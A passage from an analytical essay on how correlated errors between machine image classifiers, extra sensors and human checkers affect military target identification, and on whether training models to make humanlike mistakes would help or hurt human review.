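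A different sensor is more promising, because it changes what the program receives. Paint that fools a colour camera may not affect a heat camera or a radar. If programs for two sensors each erred on 5% of cases, with a κ of 0.1, they would both be wrong on about 0.7% of cases. Nobody seems to have published κ for military sensors, though. Bad weather, or a decoy with a heater and a metal skin, could affect several sensors at once. No combination of sensors would have helped with the tanks in Somalia, which were real tanks with children inside.

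### Should machines make more humanlike mistakes?

Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could train models to make more humanlike mistakes. Developers already use people's ratings to train chatbots, and they could penalize mistakes more heavily when people find them unintelligible. Existing safeguards would then work better for the machine, because instructors could rehearse its likely errors and operators could use their own experience to guess which scenes might cause them.

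According to the joint-error formula, raising κ between the machine and its human checker from 0.07 to 0.33, the level between two people, would raise the share of cases on which both err from 0.6% to 1.8%, if each still erred on 5% of cases. A checker who looks at the picture independently would then miss three times as many wrong labels. The change would make no difference to a checker who sees only the label.

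Much depends on which part of the error becomes more humanlike. Suppose that training changes only the content, so that the program fails on the same pictures as before but gives more plausible labels. It might now label a bus "military lorry" instead of "jigsaw puzzle". This is probably the worst outcome for a hurried analyst, who could have dismissed "jigsaw puzzle" at a glance. It would also be as hard as before to predict which pictures the program will get wrong.

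If training instead changed where the program fails, so that it erred mainly on pictures that people also find hard, operators would know when to be careful. They could hold fire on a blurred vehicle at dusk and ask for another sensor. But their own judgment would be a weaker check, because they are also likely to be wrong about those pictures. Such training makes sense for a drone that will attack without a human check and can be set to avoid difficult scenes, but less sense where a person with a clear picture and enough time reviews every target.

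Liu and colleagues suggest pairing a humanlike classifier with a conventional one, which would avoid part of this problem. The humanlike classifier would probably be less accurate at first, but it could catch some of the conventional one's errors, as a person does, without getting bored or needing ten minutes per target. Nobody has yet built a classifier whose errors match people's as closely as another person's do. If such a classifier worked, a human checker would add less to the pair, since it would already have caught many of the errors that a person would notice.
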